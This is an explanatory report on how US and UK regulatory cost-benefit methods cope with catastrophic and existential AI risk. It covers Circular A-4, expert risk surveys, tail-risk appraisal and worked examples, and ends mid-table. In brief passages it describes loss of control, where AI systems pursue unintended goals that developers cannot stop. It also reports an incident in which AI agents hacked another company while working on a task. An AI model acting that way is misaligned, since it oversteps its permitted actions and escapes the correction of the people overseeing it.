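# Regulatory cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic and existential AI risk

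## Cost-benefit analysis and the problem of extreme AI harms

Cost-benefit analysis (CBA) is a method of judging a policy by expressing all its gains and losses in money and comparing the totals. US texts often call it benefit-cost analysis. Governments use it mainly for regulation. Before a safety or environmental rule takes effect, the agency responsible estimates what the rule will cost, what harm it will prevent, and whether preventing that harm is worth the cost. The resulting document is called a regulatory impact analysis.

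US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993, when President Clinton issued Executive Order 12866 (Robinson 2025, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office, oversees these assessments and issues guidance for them in Circular A-4. OMB updated the circular in 2023, for the first time in twenty years, and the Trump administration rescinded the new version in January 2025.

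Most of the hazards that agencies assess with cost-benefit analysis, such as polluted air, contaminated water and unsafe vehicles, have a record of past harm. Many AI researchers now think advanced AI could kill millions of people or end human life. A rule to prevent this would have costs much like those of any other rule, but its benefit would be a small reduction in the chance of something that has never happened.

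### How an agency makes the analysis

*Regulatory Impact Analysis* is a step-by-step primer from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the branch of OMB that reviews draft rules. An agency starts by explaining why the rule is needed. Often the reason is a market failure, such as when a factory's pollution harms people who have no say in its business.

The agency next sets a baseline, its best forecast of the world without the rule. If half the firms in an industry would have installed a safety device anyway, the agency credits the rule only with the other half. The agency also picks a time horizon long enough to capture the important effects but no longer than it can reasonably predict.

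The agency then draws up options. At a minimum, it compares its preferred rule with a stricter version and a looser one, and it has to consider not regulating at all. It lists the effects of each option, including good and bad side effects. In the primer's example, stricter fuel-economy standards for light trucks can reduce emissions from refineries but can also make the trucks less safe. The agency lists taxes and fees separately because they move money from one group to another without using up resources. For the remaining effects, Robinson suggests counting the inputs a rule requires as costs and the resulting changes in people's welfare as benefits, with a harmful side effect counted in the same category as the gain it offsets.

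Cost-benefit analysis also requires deciding whose gains and losses to count, an issue economists call standing. An analysis might count only one country's residents or everyone in the world. The primer directs US agencies to focus on US citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately.

Assigning monetary values to effects is the most contentious step. The usual measure is willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. Agencies prefer to infer it from people's behavior in real markets and use surveys where no market exists.

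For deaths, the measure takes the form of the value of a statistical life (VSL): the sum people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million and could expect one death fewer, so the VSL is $10 million. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs warns that the figure covers small risks only and puts no price on any individual's life. Its primer gives an older range of $5 million to $9 million; Jones (2025), an economist, puts current US practice at around $10 million in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

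Costs often come early and benefits late, so the agency discounts both, scaling future sums down to their present value at a yearly rate called the discount rate. At 3%, a benefit of $100 ten years away counts as about $74 today, and at 7% as about $51. The primer requires results at both rates. The 7% rate approximates the return on private capital, and the 3% rate approximates the rate at which society trades consumption now for consumption later.

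The agency should normally choose the option with the largest net benefit (benefits minus costs), while also considering fairness and effects it could not put a dollar value on. OMB's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a companion list of frequently asked questions, tells agencies to emphasize net benefits rather than the ratio of benefits to costs. A rule that costs $1 million and yields $5 million in benefits has a higher ratio than one that costs $100 million and yields $200 million, but its net benefit is only $4 million, compared with $100 million for the larger rule.

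The last step is to account for uncertainty. The agency describes a set of scenarios, estimates the costs and benefits in each, and reports a range together with a central estimate. The central estimate is the expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-four chance of saving 100 lives has an expected value of 25 lives saved.

Cost-benefit analysis weights possible outcomes by their probabilities, but sometimes no one can assign well-founded probabilities to them. This is called deep uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. An analyst can still describe what might happen, but can't calculate a reliable expected value.

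Real analyses often fall short of this scheme even for familiar hazards. Robinson points out that many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and some have no numerical estimate of benefits. She also highlights Circular A-4's own warning to analysts that "you cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula".

### An ordinary case: guards on factory presses

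A hypothetical machine-safety rule shows how cost-benefit analysis works in the kind of case it suits well. Suppose 50,000 workers operate 15,000 industrial presses, and accident records show a steady ten deaths a year over a decade. A proposed rule would require a guard on every press. Each guard costs $20,000 and lasts ten years, so the rule costs $300 million upfront.

Engineers have tested the guard and think it equally likely to prevent 40% or 80% of the deaths. The expected reduction is 60%, or six deaths a year, which is worth $60 million a year at $10 million per statistical life. Each worker's yearly risk of death falls by 1.2 in 10,000, and the same VSL implies that each would pay $1,200 a year for the improvement, an amount a worker could afford.

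Discounting ten years of benefits and subtracting the $300 million gives these results:

| Share of deaths the guard prevents | Deaths avoided per year | Net benefit at 3% | Net benefit at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | $41 million | −$19 million |
| 60% (expected value) | 6 | $212 million | $121 million |
| 80% | 8 | $382 million | $262 million |

The rule passes comfortably on the central estimate and fails only if the guard works less well than expected and the higher discount rate applies. An official who doubts the result can commission another test of the guard, or require guards in a few factories first and count the accidents.

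### Which AI harms are at issue, and how likely experts think they are

One danger is large-scale misuse, in which people use AI to build biological weapons or to cripple power grids and hospitals. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and their developers can no longer stop or correct them. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives a small real example from the summer of 2026, when some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company while solving a problem. Either danger could in principle end in human extinction.

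A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a national or global scale, such as a million or more deaths. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Surveys define these terms differently, so each number below needs to be accompanied by the definition used.

The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that polled published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its central question, as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), concerns "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 round, the median answer was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

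The latest round ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on the general form of the question. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The analysis covered 1,580 people, and about one in ten of those invited replied.

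The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports lower figures for a differently defined event. Between May and June 2026 the institute questioned a standing panel of AI experts about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It asked for separate forecasts for a world of slow AI progress up to 2030, with AI as a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

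| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, and 35% among the general public.

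*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses another threshold for catastrophe, roughly a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so a very costly event with few deaths would qualify. The study took 272 experts through three rounds of questions in late 2025. They rated 24 kinds of AI risk, including weapons and cyberattacks, false information and the concentration of power. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% if business went on as usual. If governments and firms adopted pragmatic safeguards, five risks remained above 10%.

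Some people in the AI industry give estimates higher than the survey medians. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, the Los Angeles Times reports.

### Where the method comes under strain

The press rule was based on ten years of accident records. No comparable record exists for human extinction, and nobody could compile one. Portfolio makes the same point about the AI Impacts figures, which are expert judgements about an unprecedented risk, not measured frequencies. A cost-benefit analysis would nevertheless use them as it used the accident records, to estimate the probability of harm. A rule's expected benefit is proportional to the probability it removes, so an agency that doubles its estimate of that probability also doubles its estimate of the benefit.

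The size of the loss creates a separate problem for using VSL. VSL is estimated from choices about small risks, mostly in the labour market, that involve small sums such as the press worker's $1,200. Jones applies the $10 million figure to a 1% risk of death and gets a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US output per head, so people could not all pay it out of a year's income. Economists call a change marginal when it is small enough to leave incomes and prices roughly unchanged, and a loss this large is not marginal.

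When a harm is irreversible, an agency can't correct a mistaken analysis afterward, as it usually can. If a rule requiring guards on presses turns out to be useless, the agency can repeal it, and if the agency wrongly rejected the rule, it can see the mistake in the next decade's accident figures. After human extinction, nobody would be left to revise the analysis. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A permanent loss also extends far beyond any period that an agency can forecast, and it includes the lives of everyone who would otherwise have been born.

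Most of the people at risk live outside the country writing the rule. US residents are about 4% of the world's population, so an analysis that gives standing only to them leaves out about 96% of the people an extinction would kill. One country's rule also can't remove all of the danger if developers in other countries don't follow it.

Finally, the hazard and the benefit come from the same product. A rule that slows AI development may also slow AI's benefits, whereas a safety guard leaves a press working much as before. According to the Los Angeles Times, AI systems have already helped to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades and to speed up scientific discovery. They have also helped to design new viruses, which could count as a benefit or a harm. Lost or delayed benefits count against a rule just as compliance costs do, and they may be larger.

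### The example rule

A hypothetical case shows how much each of these difficulties matters. Suppose the US government proposes a safety rule for advanced AI with a total cost of $100 billion in present value. The analysis gives standing to the 340 million US residents and values each statistical life at $10 million.

With those inputs, the death of every resident is a loss of 340 million times $10 million, or $3,400 trillion, roughly a hundred times the country's annual output. The rule's expected benefit is that loss multiplied by how much the rule reduces its probability. A reduction of about 1 in 34,000 would cover the rule's cost.

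The calculation uses deliberately simple inputs. It counts extinction as the only harm the rule prevents, assumes it would happen at once, and assigns no value to people abroad or to future generations. It also applies a VSL meant for small risks to an entire population, and it takes the $100 billion as given, although the value of the delayed benefits included in that figure is disputed.

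## What US regulatory guidance requires when probabilities are uncertain

Whether the example rule passes a cost-benefit test depends on how much it would reduce the probability of extinction, which nobody knows. An agency proposing the rule would still have to address that reduction in its analysis. White House guidance covers how agencies should handle uncertain probabilities, and the version now in force dates from 2003.

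### The order, the review office and the circular

The White House has required cost-benefit analysis for most of the costliest federal rules since the early 1980s, a practice that predates Executive Order 12866. Leiserson notes this in *Reforming regulation*, an October 2026 proposal to exempt tax and benefit rules from the requirement.

Under the 1993 order, an agency sends each significant draft rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which can ask for changes or return the draft. If the rule is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the agency must also submit a full cost-benefit analysis. It may proceed only if it determines, with reasons, that the benefits "justify" the costs. President Reagan's earlier order had required benefits to "outweigh" costs. "Justify" is a softer standard that leaves room for benefits an agency can describe but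 not measure.

Until 2025, independent commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission did not have to send their rules to OIRA. Executive Order 14215 ended that exemption, and OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains the commissions' new duties. An AI safety rule would therefore go through the same review whether a cabinet department or a commission wrote it.

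*OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"* (Bolten, 2003) is the manual for the analysis itself. Bolten, then director of OMB, sent it to agency heads on September 17, 2003, as a refinement of the office's 1996 guide to best practices. OMB said at the time that it wanted more formal probability analysis for important rules where the underlying science is uncertain, and more systematic treatment of effects that agencies can't express in dollars, such as effects on privacy.

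### What agencies must do under the 2003 circular

Every agency must disclose the main uncertainties in each important input, covering both the data and the results. It should also run a sensitivity analysis, changing an assumption within a plausible range and recalculating the net benefit. For a rule with economic effects of $1 billion or more a year, the agency must also present a formal probabilistic analysis. To do this, it assigns probabilities to a range of values for each uncertain input, then combines them into a distribution of possible net benefits.

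The Center for Effective Government's *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* reports that when OMB first proposed the $1 billion threshold, a watchdog group objected that it seemed arbitrary. OMB kept it in the final circular. The example rule is well above the threshold. Even if firms paid its $100 billion cost in equal yearly amounts forever, they would pay $3 billion a year at a 3% discount rate.

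A sensitivity analysis of the example rule might test three values for the reduction in extinction risk:

| Reduction in the probability of extinction | Expected benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion | $240 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | −$66 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $3.4 billion | −$97 billion |

OMB advises agencies to look for the value at which the net benefit changes sign, and to investigate further if plausible assumptions fall on both sides of it. An agency regulating air pollution might then commission more measurements. For the example rule, all three values look plausible and they differ by a factor of a hundred, but the agency has no obvious measurement to commission.

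The formal probabilistic analysis needs a weight for each row. Where data are missing, the circular lets an agency use expert judgment, for instance through the Delphi method. In this method, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's earlier answers. If the experts consider the three values equally likely, the average benefit is about $126 billion and the rule passes by $26 billion, even though it fails in two of the three cases. If they lower the weight on the top value from a third to a quarter and split the rest equally, the average benefit falls to $99 billion and the rule fails.

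An agency can carry out the required analysis for an AI rule, but a small shift in opinion about the most favorable case is enough to change the result. The expert surveys published so far would not resolve this, because they mostly estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and the agency needs to know how much its rule would reduce that chance.

OMB also says agencies should generally assume risk neutrality, which means treating a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million. An agency can make a different assumption if it explains why.

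When the science is too unsettled for an agency to assign probabilities to different scenarios, the 2003 circular allows it to present them without probabilities, along with any information that might help a reader judge which is most likely. The agency can describe effects that it can't quantify, or use break-even analysis to work out how large they would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs. OMB does not explain how an official should choose when the rule passes a cost-benefit test in one scenario and fails it in another.

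Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes this as a major blind spot. Its main concern is climate change, where tipping points could produce disasters of unknown probability, and it criticizes OMB's guidance as vague and possibly behind the state of the art even in 2003. It suggests the federal regulation on environmental impact statements as a better model. That regulation then required agencies to consider low-probability catastrophic consequences if credible scientific evidence, not pure conjecture, supported the analysis. The White House withdrew the regulation in 2025. Even if it had remained in force, agencies would still have argued about whether surveys of AI researchers count as credible evidence or as conjecture.

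Under the 2003 circular, an agency should also consider postponing a rule if more research could change the conclusion. If it goes ahead anyway, it should explain why the cost of further research, including any harm during the delay, exceeds the value of the information.

If the three values in the example rule are equally likely, a study that could reveal which one is correct would be worth up to $54 billion, minus any harm that occurred while the agency waited. With the study, the agency would adopt the rule only if the correct value was 1 in 10,000, so the expected net benefit would be a third of $240 billion, or $80 billion. Adopting the rule without the study would have an expected net benefit of $26 billion.

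OMB considers waiting to regulate especially attractive when a rule would force firms to make large investments that they can't recover. With AI, the harm is harder to reverse than a mistaken delay to a project, which the developer can later resume, though perhaps at a high price. OMB instructs agencies to include such harm in the cost of waiting, but an agency can do so only if it has an estimate of how likely the harm is to occur while it waits.

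### The 2023 revision

OMB published a draft revision of its 2003 circular on April 6, 2023, the day President Biden issued Executive Order 14094 to modernize regulatory review. Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, compared the 91-page draft with the 2003 text and reported that OMB had revised and expanded its guidance on several subjects, including the treatment of uncertainty. OMB released the final version on November 9.

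The revision gave agencies more room to account for people's risk aversion, instead of generally assuming risk neutrality. People are risk averse when they would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a gamble, as they do when they buy insurance.

The larger the possible loss, the more a risk-neutral analysis understates the value of preventing it. Suppose a household consumes $100,000 a year and, as economists often assume, cares equally about each 1% change in its consumption. It would pay about $690 to remove a 1% chance of losing half its consumption, an expected loss of $500. To remove a 1% chance of losing 90%, an expected loss of $900, it would pay almost $2,300. Because a risk-neutral analysis counts only the expected loss, it captures about 70% of the value of preventing the smaller loss and about 40% of the value of preventing the larger one.

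Risk aversion would therefore strengthen the case for preventing a catastrophe. But an agency would still have to estimate how likely the catastrophe is, whereas the household's calculation starts from a known 1% chance. If experts' probability estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, multiplying the value of the loss by two or three leaves most of that disagreement unresolved.

Much of the expert response was favorable. OMB (2023) reported 4,498 public comments, and an outside contractor chose nine peer reviewers. W. Kip Viscusi, one of the reviewers and a leading researcher on the value of a statistical life, called the draft "very well done". David Autor and other economists considered the changes to risk aversion, discount rates and distributional effects closer to modern economics than the old guidance. Another reviewer, Cordes (2026), still held that research had advanced enough by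 2023 to justify a substantial update.

The Legal Priorities Project, a research group that is now the Institute for Law & AI, also submitted a comment supporting more attention to a rule's effects outside the United States, particularly for harms that cross borders. Some commenters wanted OMB to make agencies always exclude those effects from their main analysis, but OMB refused. That decision could have mattered a great deal for an AI rule, because most of the people a global catastrophe would kill live abroad.

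### The return to the 2003 text

The 2023 circular applied to newly proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to most final rules only from January 1, 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). Later that month, on January 31, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). Section 6(b) instructed the director of OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the one from 2003. OMB did so in memorandum M-25-15, dated February 12, 2025. Accounts of the withdrawal give either January or February, depending on whether they refer to the order or the memorandum.

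Trump also revoked the Biden order that had led to the revision (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*). In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) replaced the 2023 version of OMB's companion guidance on federal spending programs with the 1992 version.

OMB's list of memoranda through June 24, 2026 contains no newer version of Circular A-4. OIRA issued guidance in July, but it concerns public participation in OIRA's reviews (Petersen, 2026, *New OIRA Guidance Seeks Greater Public Participation in Review of Proposed Regulations*).

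### A limit that counts only costs

Executive Order 14192 also added a cost test that an AI safety rule could fail even if its net benefits were very large. An agency that proposes a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the savings from those repeals must offset the new rule's costs. For fiscal year 2025, the total cost of all new regulations, minus the savings from repeals, had to be significantly below zero. For later years, OMB's director sets a limit on each agency's total added costs, and that limit can be negative.

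This calculation excludes benefits. Even if the example rule reduced the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, for a net benefit of $240 billion, the agency would still need to find $100 billion in savings from at least ten old rules. If those rules also protect people, repealing them would reduce that protection, but only the money firms save counts toward the offset.

A cap on costs also changes which rules an agency should prefer. An agency gets the most from a fixed allowance by choosing rules with high benefits per dollar of cost rather than those with the largest net benefit. A cheap reporting requirement for AI developers might fit within the allowance when a far more protective but expensive rule would not.

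The limit doesn't apply to regulations concerning a military, national security, homeland security or foreign affairs function, and OMB's director can exempt other categories or approve a rule that exceeds an agency's allowance. Agencies can also still issue rules that a statute requires. An administration that wanted to regulate advanced AI could probably use one of these exceptions, and might well describe its rule as a national security measure. Outside these exceptions, the order covers guidance documents and policy statements as well as formal regulations.

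Agencies have begun to write the requirement into their own procedures. In April 2026, the Department of Transportation adopted a rule requiring at least ten revocations for each new significant regulation, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). The department must normally prepare a cost-benefit analysis too, but it can skip the analysis if it explains why a safety need makes it unnecessary. It can also issue a rule whose measured costs exceed its benefits if it explains why the rule is warranted. Officials could use these exceptions for a rule against an unlikely disaster, but they would still have to find at least ten rules to revoke.

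OMB has also made repeal easier. In May 2025, it issued guidance on carrying out a presidential memorandum about repealing unlawful regulations. In October, it issued a memorandum to speed up OIRA's review of deregulatory actions in general. Law firm Sidley's *OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Issues New Guidance* (2025) connects the October memorandum to the administration's view of deregulation as a source of economic growth. If an agency repeals a rule because it exceeds the agency's legal powers, the decision depends on what the statute allows, however large the rule's benefits are. An AI rule that stretched an older statute to cover a new danger would be exposed to that kind of repeal.

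### Risks that no agency proposes to regulate

All this guidance applies only after an agency decides to propose a rule. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, considers this a bigger obstacle than any flaw in the methods. He accepts that cost-benefit analysis handles extinction poorly, partly because summing the value of present lives leaves out all future ones. But he argues that even a perfect method would have little effect on catastrophic risks, because OIRA responds to proposals and has very little say over what agencies work on.

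Livermore traces those choices to other pressures. Congress writes agencies' mandates and budgets, courts strike down or reshape their rules, presidents appoint their leaders, and interest groups petition and sue them. After an accident, an agency may have to set aside its long-term plans. None of these pressures involves formally comparing the costs and benefits of the rules an agency might write. A court will not normally overturn a rule on the grounds that the agency could have done more good by working on something else.

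Under this arrangement, an agency that does nothing about a catastrophic risk never has to compare the costs and benefits of doing nothing. Livermore calls it a caricature to say that agencies always try to regulate as much as possible, since they also fail to act. If they did always try, the arrangement would work, because they would propose every worthwhile rule along with many bad ones, and OIRA would only have to stop the bad ones. He thinks inaction is far more likely than a reckless rule to make a catastrophe worse, and his examples include pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced AI.

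Livermore proposes that OIRA lead a government-wide Catastrophic Risk Review. OIRA would work with other agencies and hold at least one round of public comment to look for measures whose benefits justify their costs, which could include regulations, research subsidies and new legislation. After working through the backlog of neglected risks, OIRA would update the review regularly. Livermore wants Congress to fund the extra work because he considers OIRA severely overstretched already.

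The proposal has precedents. Under President George W. Bush, OIRA sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to take up particular problems. In 2001, for example, it pressed the Food and Drug Administration to finish a rule on labeling trans fats. Under President Obama, agencies had to look for existing rules to reform, which led to substantial savings.

AI fits Livermore's diagnosis well. Executive Order 12866 directs agencies to consider the degree of different risks when they set priorities, but only risks within their jurisdiction. The Department of Transportation can regulate self-driving cars and the Food and Drug Administration can regulate medical software, but Congress has given no agency general authority to set safety rules for the most capable AI systems. OMB's AI memoranda from 2025 and the first half of 2026 deal with how the government uses and buys AI. Unless an agency takes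 on the problem, nobody in the executive branch has to produce the analysis assumed in the example rule.

The proposed remedy fits AI less well. The trans fat letter went to an agency that already had the legal power to act and was working on a rule. A letter about loss of control over AI would have no obvious recipient, so the review's main product might be a recommendation to Congress. Livermore allows for this by asking the review to identify gaps in legal authority, but OIRA cannot make Congress fill them.

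He also claims that for almost every category of catastrophic risk, officials could already take steps that would pass a cost-benefit test under current methods. Astronomers can use craters and sky surveys to estimate how often asteroids hit Earth. An agency reviewing AI, however, would face the same hundredfold disagreement as the agency in the example, and it could reach either verdict depending on which experts it trusted. It could more easily justify cheap measures, such as research or incident reporting, than a $100 billion rule.

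Finally, OIRA works for the president. In some of its prompt letters, the Bush administration asked agencies to loosen rules, and a review of AI under a deregulatory president could lead to similar requests. Even if the review recommended a strict safety rule, an agency adopting it would have to satisfy Executive Order 14192 or get an exemption from OMB, which includes OIRA.

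## What UK appraisal guidance says about tail risks

HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, published the current edition of its appraisal manual, *The Green Book (2026)*, in February 2026, whereas US agencies use a text from 2003. Appraisal is the British term for assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different ways to meet a government objective. The manual has three sentences on tail risks, which are rare outcomes with extreme costs, and gives a pandemic as its example.

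### How the guidance applies to regulation

The Treasury wrote the manual mainly for public spending, but departments should also use it for impact assessments of new regulations. The UK government's *Better Regulation Framework* (2023) sets out the procedure for those assessments. A department must have sufficient evidence that the risk of not regulating is "credible and real", and it must consider alternatives such as voluntary standards. As in the US, officials could disagree about whether surveys of AI researchers provide sufficient evidence.

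If a rule would change businesses' direct costs by more than £10 million a year, the department normally sends an early options assessment to the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent advisory body. The committee rates the case for regulating as green or red. A department can proceed despite a red rating, but it must report the committee's opinion when it asks other ministers to agree to the rule. A final impact assessment goes to Parliament with the legislation.

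The £10 million threshold applies to a rule's cost to businesses, regardless of how much danger the rule addresses. A cheap reporting rule for AI developers could therefore avoid the committee's scrutiny, although this exemption does not apply to bills. Ministers can also agree to skip the process for an urgent safety measure and present the analysis to Parliament later.

Expensive rules need stronger evidence. In February 2026, the Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) rated the impact assessment for a new building standard in England "not fit for purpose". The department had estimated a yearly cost to business of £52.5 million and a net benefit to society of £874 million. The committee said effects of that size, on so many businesses, required stronger evidence. It wanted a fuller comparison of the alternatives and more analysis of exempting small firms. An AI rule costing billions would presumably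 need evidence at least as strong.

### Ranges, averages and percentiles

The simplest way to express uncertainty under the Green Book is to give a central estimate and a range. The Treasury defines the central estimate as the most likely value, and the range as the lowest and highest values an effect might reasonably take. This works poorly for rare disasters. If a factory has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exploding this year, the central estimate of deaths from an explosion this year is zero.

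Analysts may sometimes use an expected value as the central estimate instead. The Treasury warns that estimating the necessary probabilities is often difficult and subjective, and suggests using objective evidence where possible, such as past attendance to predict how many people will use a service each day. It accepts that analysts can't calculate reliable expected values for every proposal. The US circular is stricter and requires a formal probabilistic analysis for the largest rules.

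An analyst can also report a confidence interval, a range that has a stated probability of containing the true value. In the Treasury's example, a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 140 patients a day means there is a 90% chance that a clinic's patient numbers on a given day will fall in that range.

A P90 value is the level that 90% of cases stay below. To find the P90 cost of a new road, an analyst lists comparable roads from cheapest to most expensive and takes the cost at the 90th percentile.

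### Why a P90 value misses a rare disaster

The Treasury tells analysts to consider tail risks "proportionately" and warns that confidence intervals and P90 values often fail to capture them. A simple example shows why. Suppose a chemical store causes between zero and £10 million of routine damage a year, with every amount in that range equally likely. It also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an explosion. The table shows how the figures change with the cost of the explosion:

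| Cost of an explosion | P90 of yearly damage | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| No explosion possible | £9 million | £5 million |
| £5 billion | £9 million | £10 million |
| £50 billion | £9 million | £55 million |
| £500 billion | £9 million | £505 million |

The P90 stays the same because it marks where the worst 10% of years begin and does not depend on how bad those years get. A 90% confidence interval has the same defect, running from about £0.5 million to £9.5 million in every row. Looking further ahead helps little, because the chance of an explosion is still only about 1% over ten years, the Treasury's standard period for appraising a regulation.

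The choice of measure can reverse a decision. Suppose a safety system costs £20 million a year and would prevent an explosion that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause £50 billion of damage. The system reduces expected damage by £50 million a year, so it is worth buying. An analyst who compared only P90 values would conclude that it had no benefit.

The Treasury's warning is correct, but "proportionately" could mean very different things. One analyst might give the explosion little attention because it is so unlikely, while another might give it most of the attention because, at a cost of £50 billion, it accounts for about 90% of expected damage. The Treasury generally advises matching the effort put into an appraisal to the proposal's scale, cost, complexity and risk, which is compatible with both approaches. It has promised more detail on how thorough the case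 for different kinds of spending proposal should be, but acknowledged in a June 2026 progress report, *Green Book Review 2025 One year on*, that it had yet to provide this.

### Scenarios, options and simulations

Scenario analysis lets an analyst consider a disaster without first estimating its probability. The analyst describes several plausible futures and asks whether a proposal would be good value in each. The Treasury already requires this for climate change. For proposals that run to 2040 or beyond, analysts must consider one future with 2°C of warming and another with 4°C. The Treasury says analysts can't assign probabilities to these scenarios because they represent plausible futures rather than measurable likelihoods.

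The Green Book has no equivalent scenarios for AI, but an analyst could construct some. The Forecasting Research Institute's worlds of slow and rapid AI progress would be a reasonable start. *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, a September 2026 post by an actuary on the Government Actuary's Department's blog, supports this general approach. It includes AI among the issues that involve deep uncertainty and recommends testing how well decisions hold up across a range of futures. The post mainly concerns long-term reforms, including the use of AI in public services, and concedes that such testing remains difficult to do consistently across government.

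As in the US, officials would still have to make a choice if a rule passed in one scenario and failed in another.

Real options analysis examines whether the government can keep its plans flexible and act later, when it knows more. Suppose a full set of AI controls costs £10 billion, while a standby law allowing ministers to impose them quickly costs £200 million. If there is a 5% chance of a warning sign that would lead ministers to use the law, the expected cost of the law and any controls imposed under it is £700 million, far less than the cost of imposing the controls now. However, the standby law does nothing about a disaster that comes without warning.

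To compare the two policies, the analyst needs to know how likely a disaster is and how often there would be enough warning. The Treasury recommends real options analysis for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse, but cautions that the probabilities this method requires can give the results "spurious accuracy".

For proposals with high costs and high risks, the Treasury suggests more advanced methods such as Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. A simulation can still miss a rare disaster. If an analyst simulated 1,000 years at the chemical store, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no explosions. A simulation of 100,000 years would include about 100 explosions and give a much better estimate of the average damage.

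Simulating more years would not correct a bad estimate of the chance of an explosion, because the analyst supplies that figure at the start. A simulation of an AI catastrophe would have the same limitation. It could combine the experts' probabilities with other uncertain inputs, but couldn't show which experts were right.

### Effects that analysts cannot price

British analysts can also leave the main benefit of a rule out of the monetary total. The Treasury wants them to put a monetary value on each effect where possible. If they can't, they should quantify it in another way, such as by the number of species a project would harm, or describe it in words if that isn't feasible either. The Treasury calls effects without a monetary value unmonetisable and gives national security as an example.

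The Green Book defines national security as the government's ability to protect UK citizens and interests, including cyber security and public safety. This definition is broad enough that an analyst could reasonably apply it to many AI dangers, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, attacks on power grids or a loss of control over AI systems.

The Treasury notes that defense creates value by keeping the peace, which is hard to express in pounds. Departments therefore usually assess defense proposals with cost-effectiveness analysis, in which they put a monetary value only on the costs. If ministers decided that AI developers must be able to shut down any model within an hour, an analyst using the same method would compare the costs of ways to achieve this, without calculating whether the objective was worth the money.

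Recent reforms have given more prominence to effects that cannot be monetised. In January 2025, the Chancellor ordered a review after complaints that appraisal methods favoured London and the south-east of England. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found no conclusive evidence of regional bias in the method, but it found that officials relied too heavily on benefit-cost ratios, which include only effects with a monetary value.

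People consulted for the review complained that some projects could get funding only if their benefit-cost ratio exceeded a threshold such as 1 or 2. This encouraged officials to spend their time finding benefits they could price, and it disadvantaged projects with other kinds of benefit. The Treasury replied that a project with a ratio below 1 could still be good value, since the ratio can leave out benefits such as reduced security risks.

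The 2026 edition tells analysts not to judge value by such thresholds. It defines value for money as a balanced judgement that includes monetary totals, unmonetisable effects, risk and the distribution of gains and losses. Proposals with low ratios should still receive rigorous scrutiny.

The review also reports feedback that the Treasury's methods suit small changes better than transformational ones. The Treasury is preparing more guidance on transformational change, which it defines as radical, permanent and qualitative. An AI catastrophe would fit that definition, but the review discusses such change in the context of investment and regional growth.

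### Appraising a rule against AI catastrophe

A British analyst would have several legitimate ways to present the $100 billion example rule. The table keeps the example's US population and value per life so that only the presentation changes:

| Treatment of the rule's benefit | Monetary benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome, no extinction with or without the rule | $0 | 0 |
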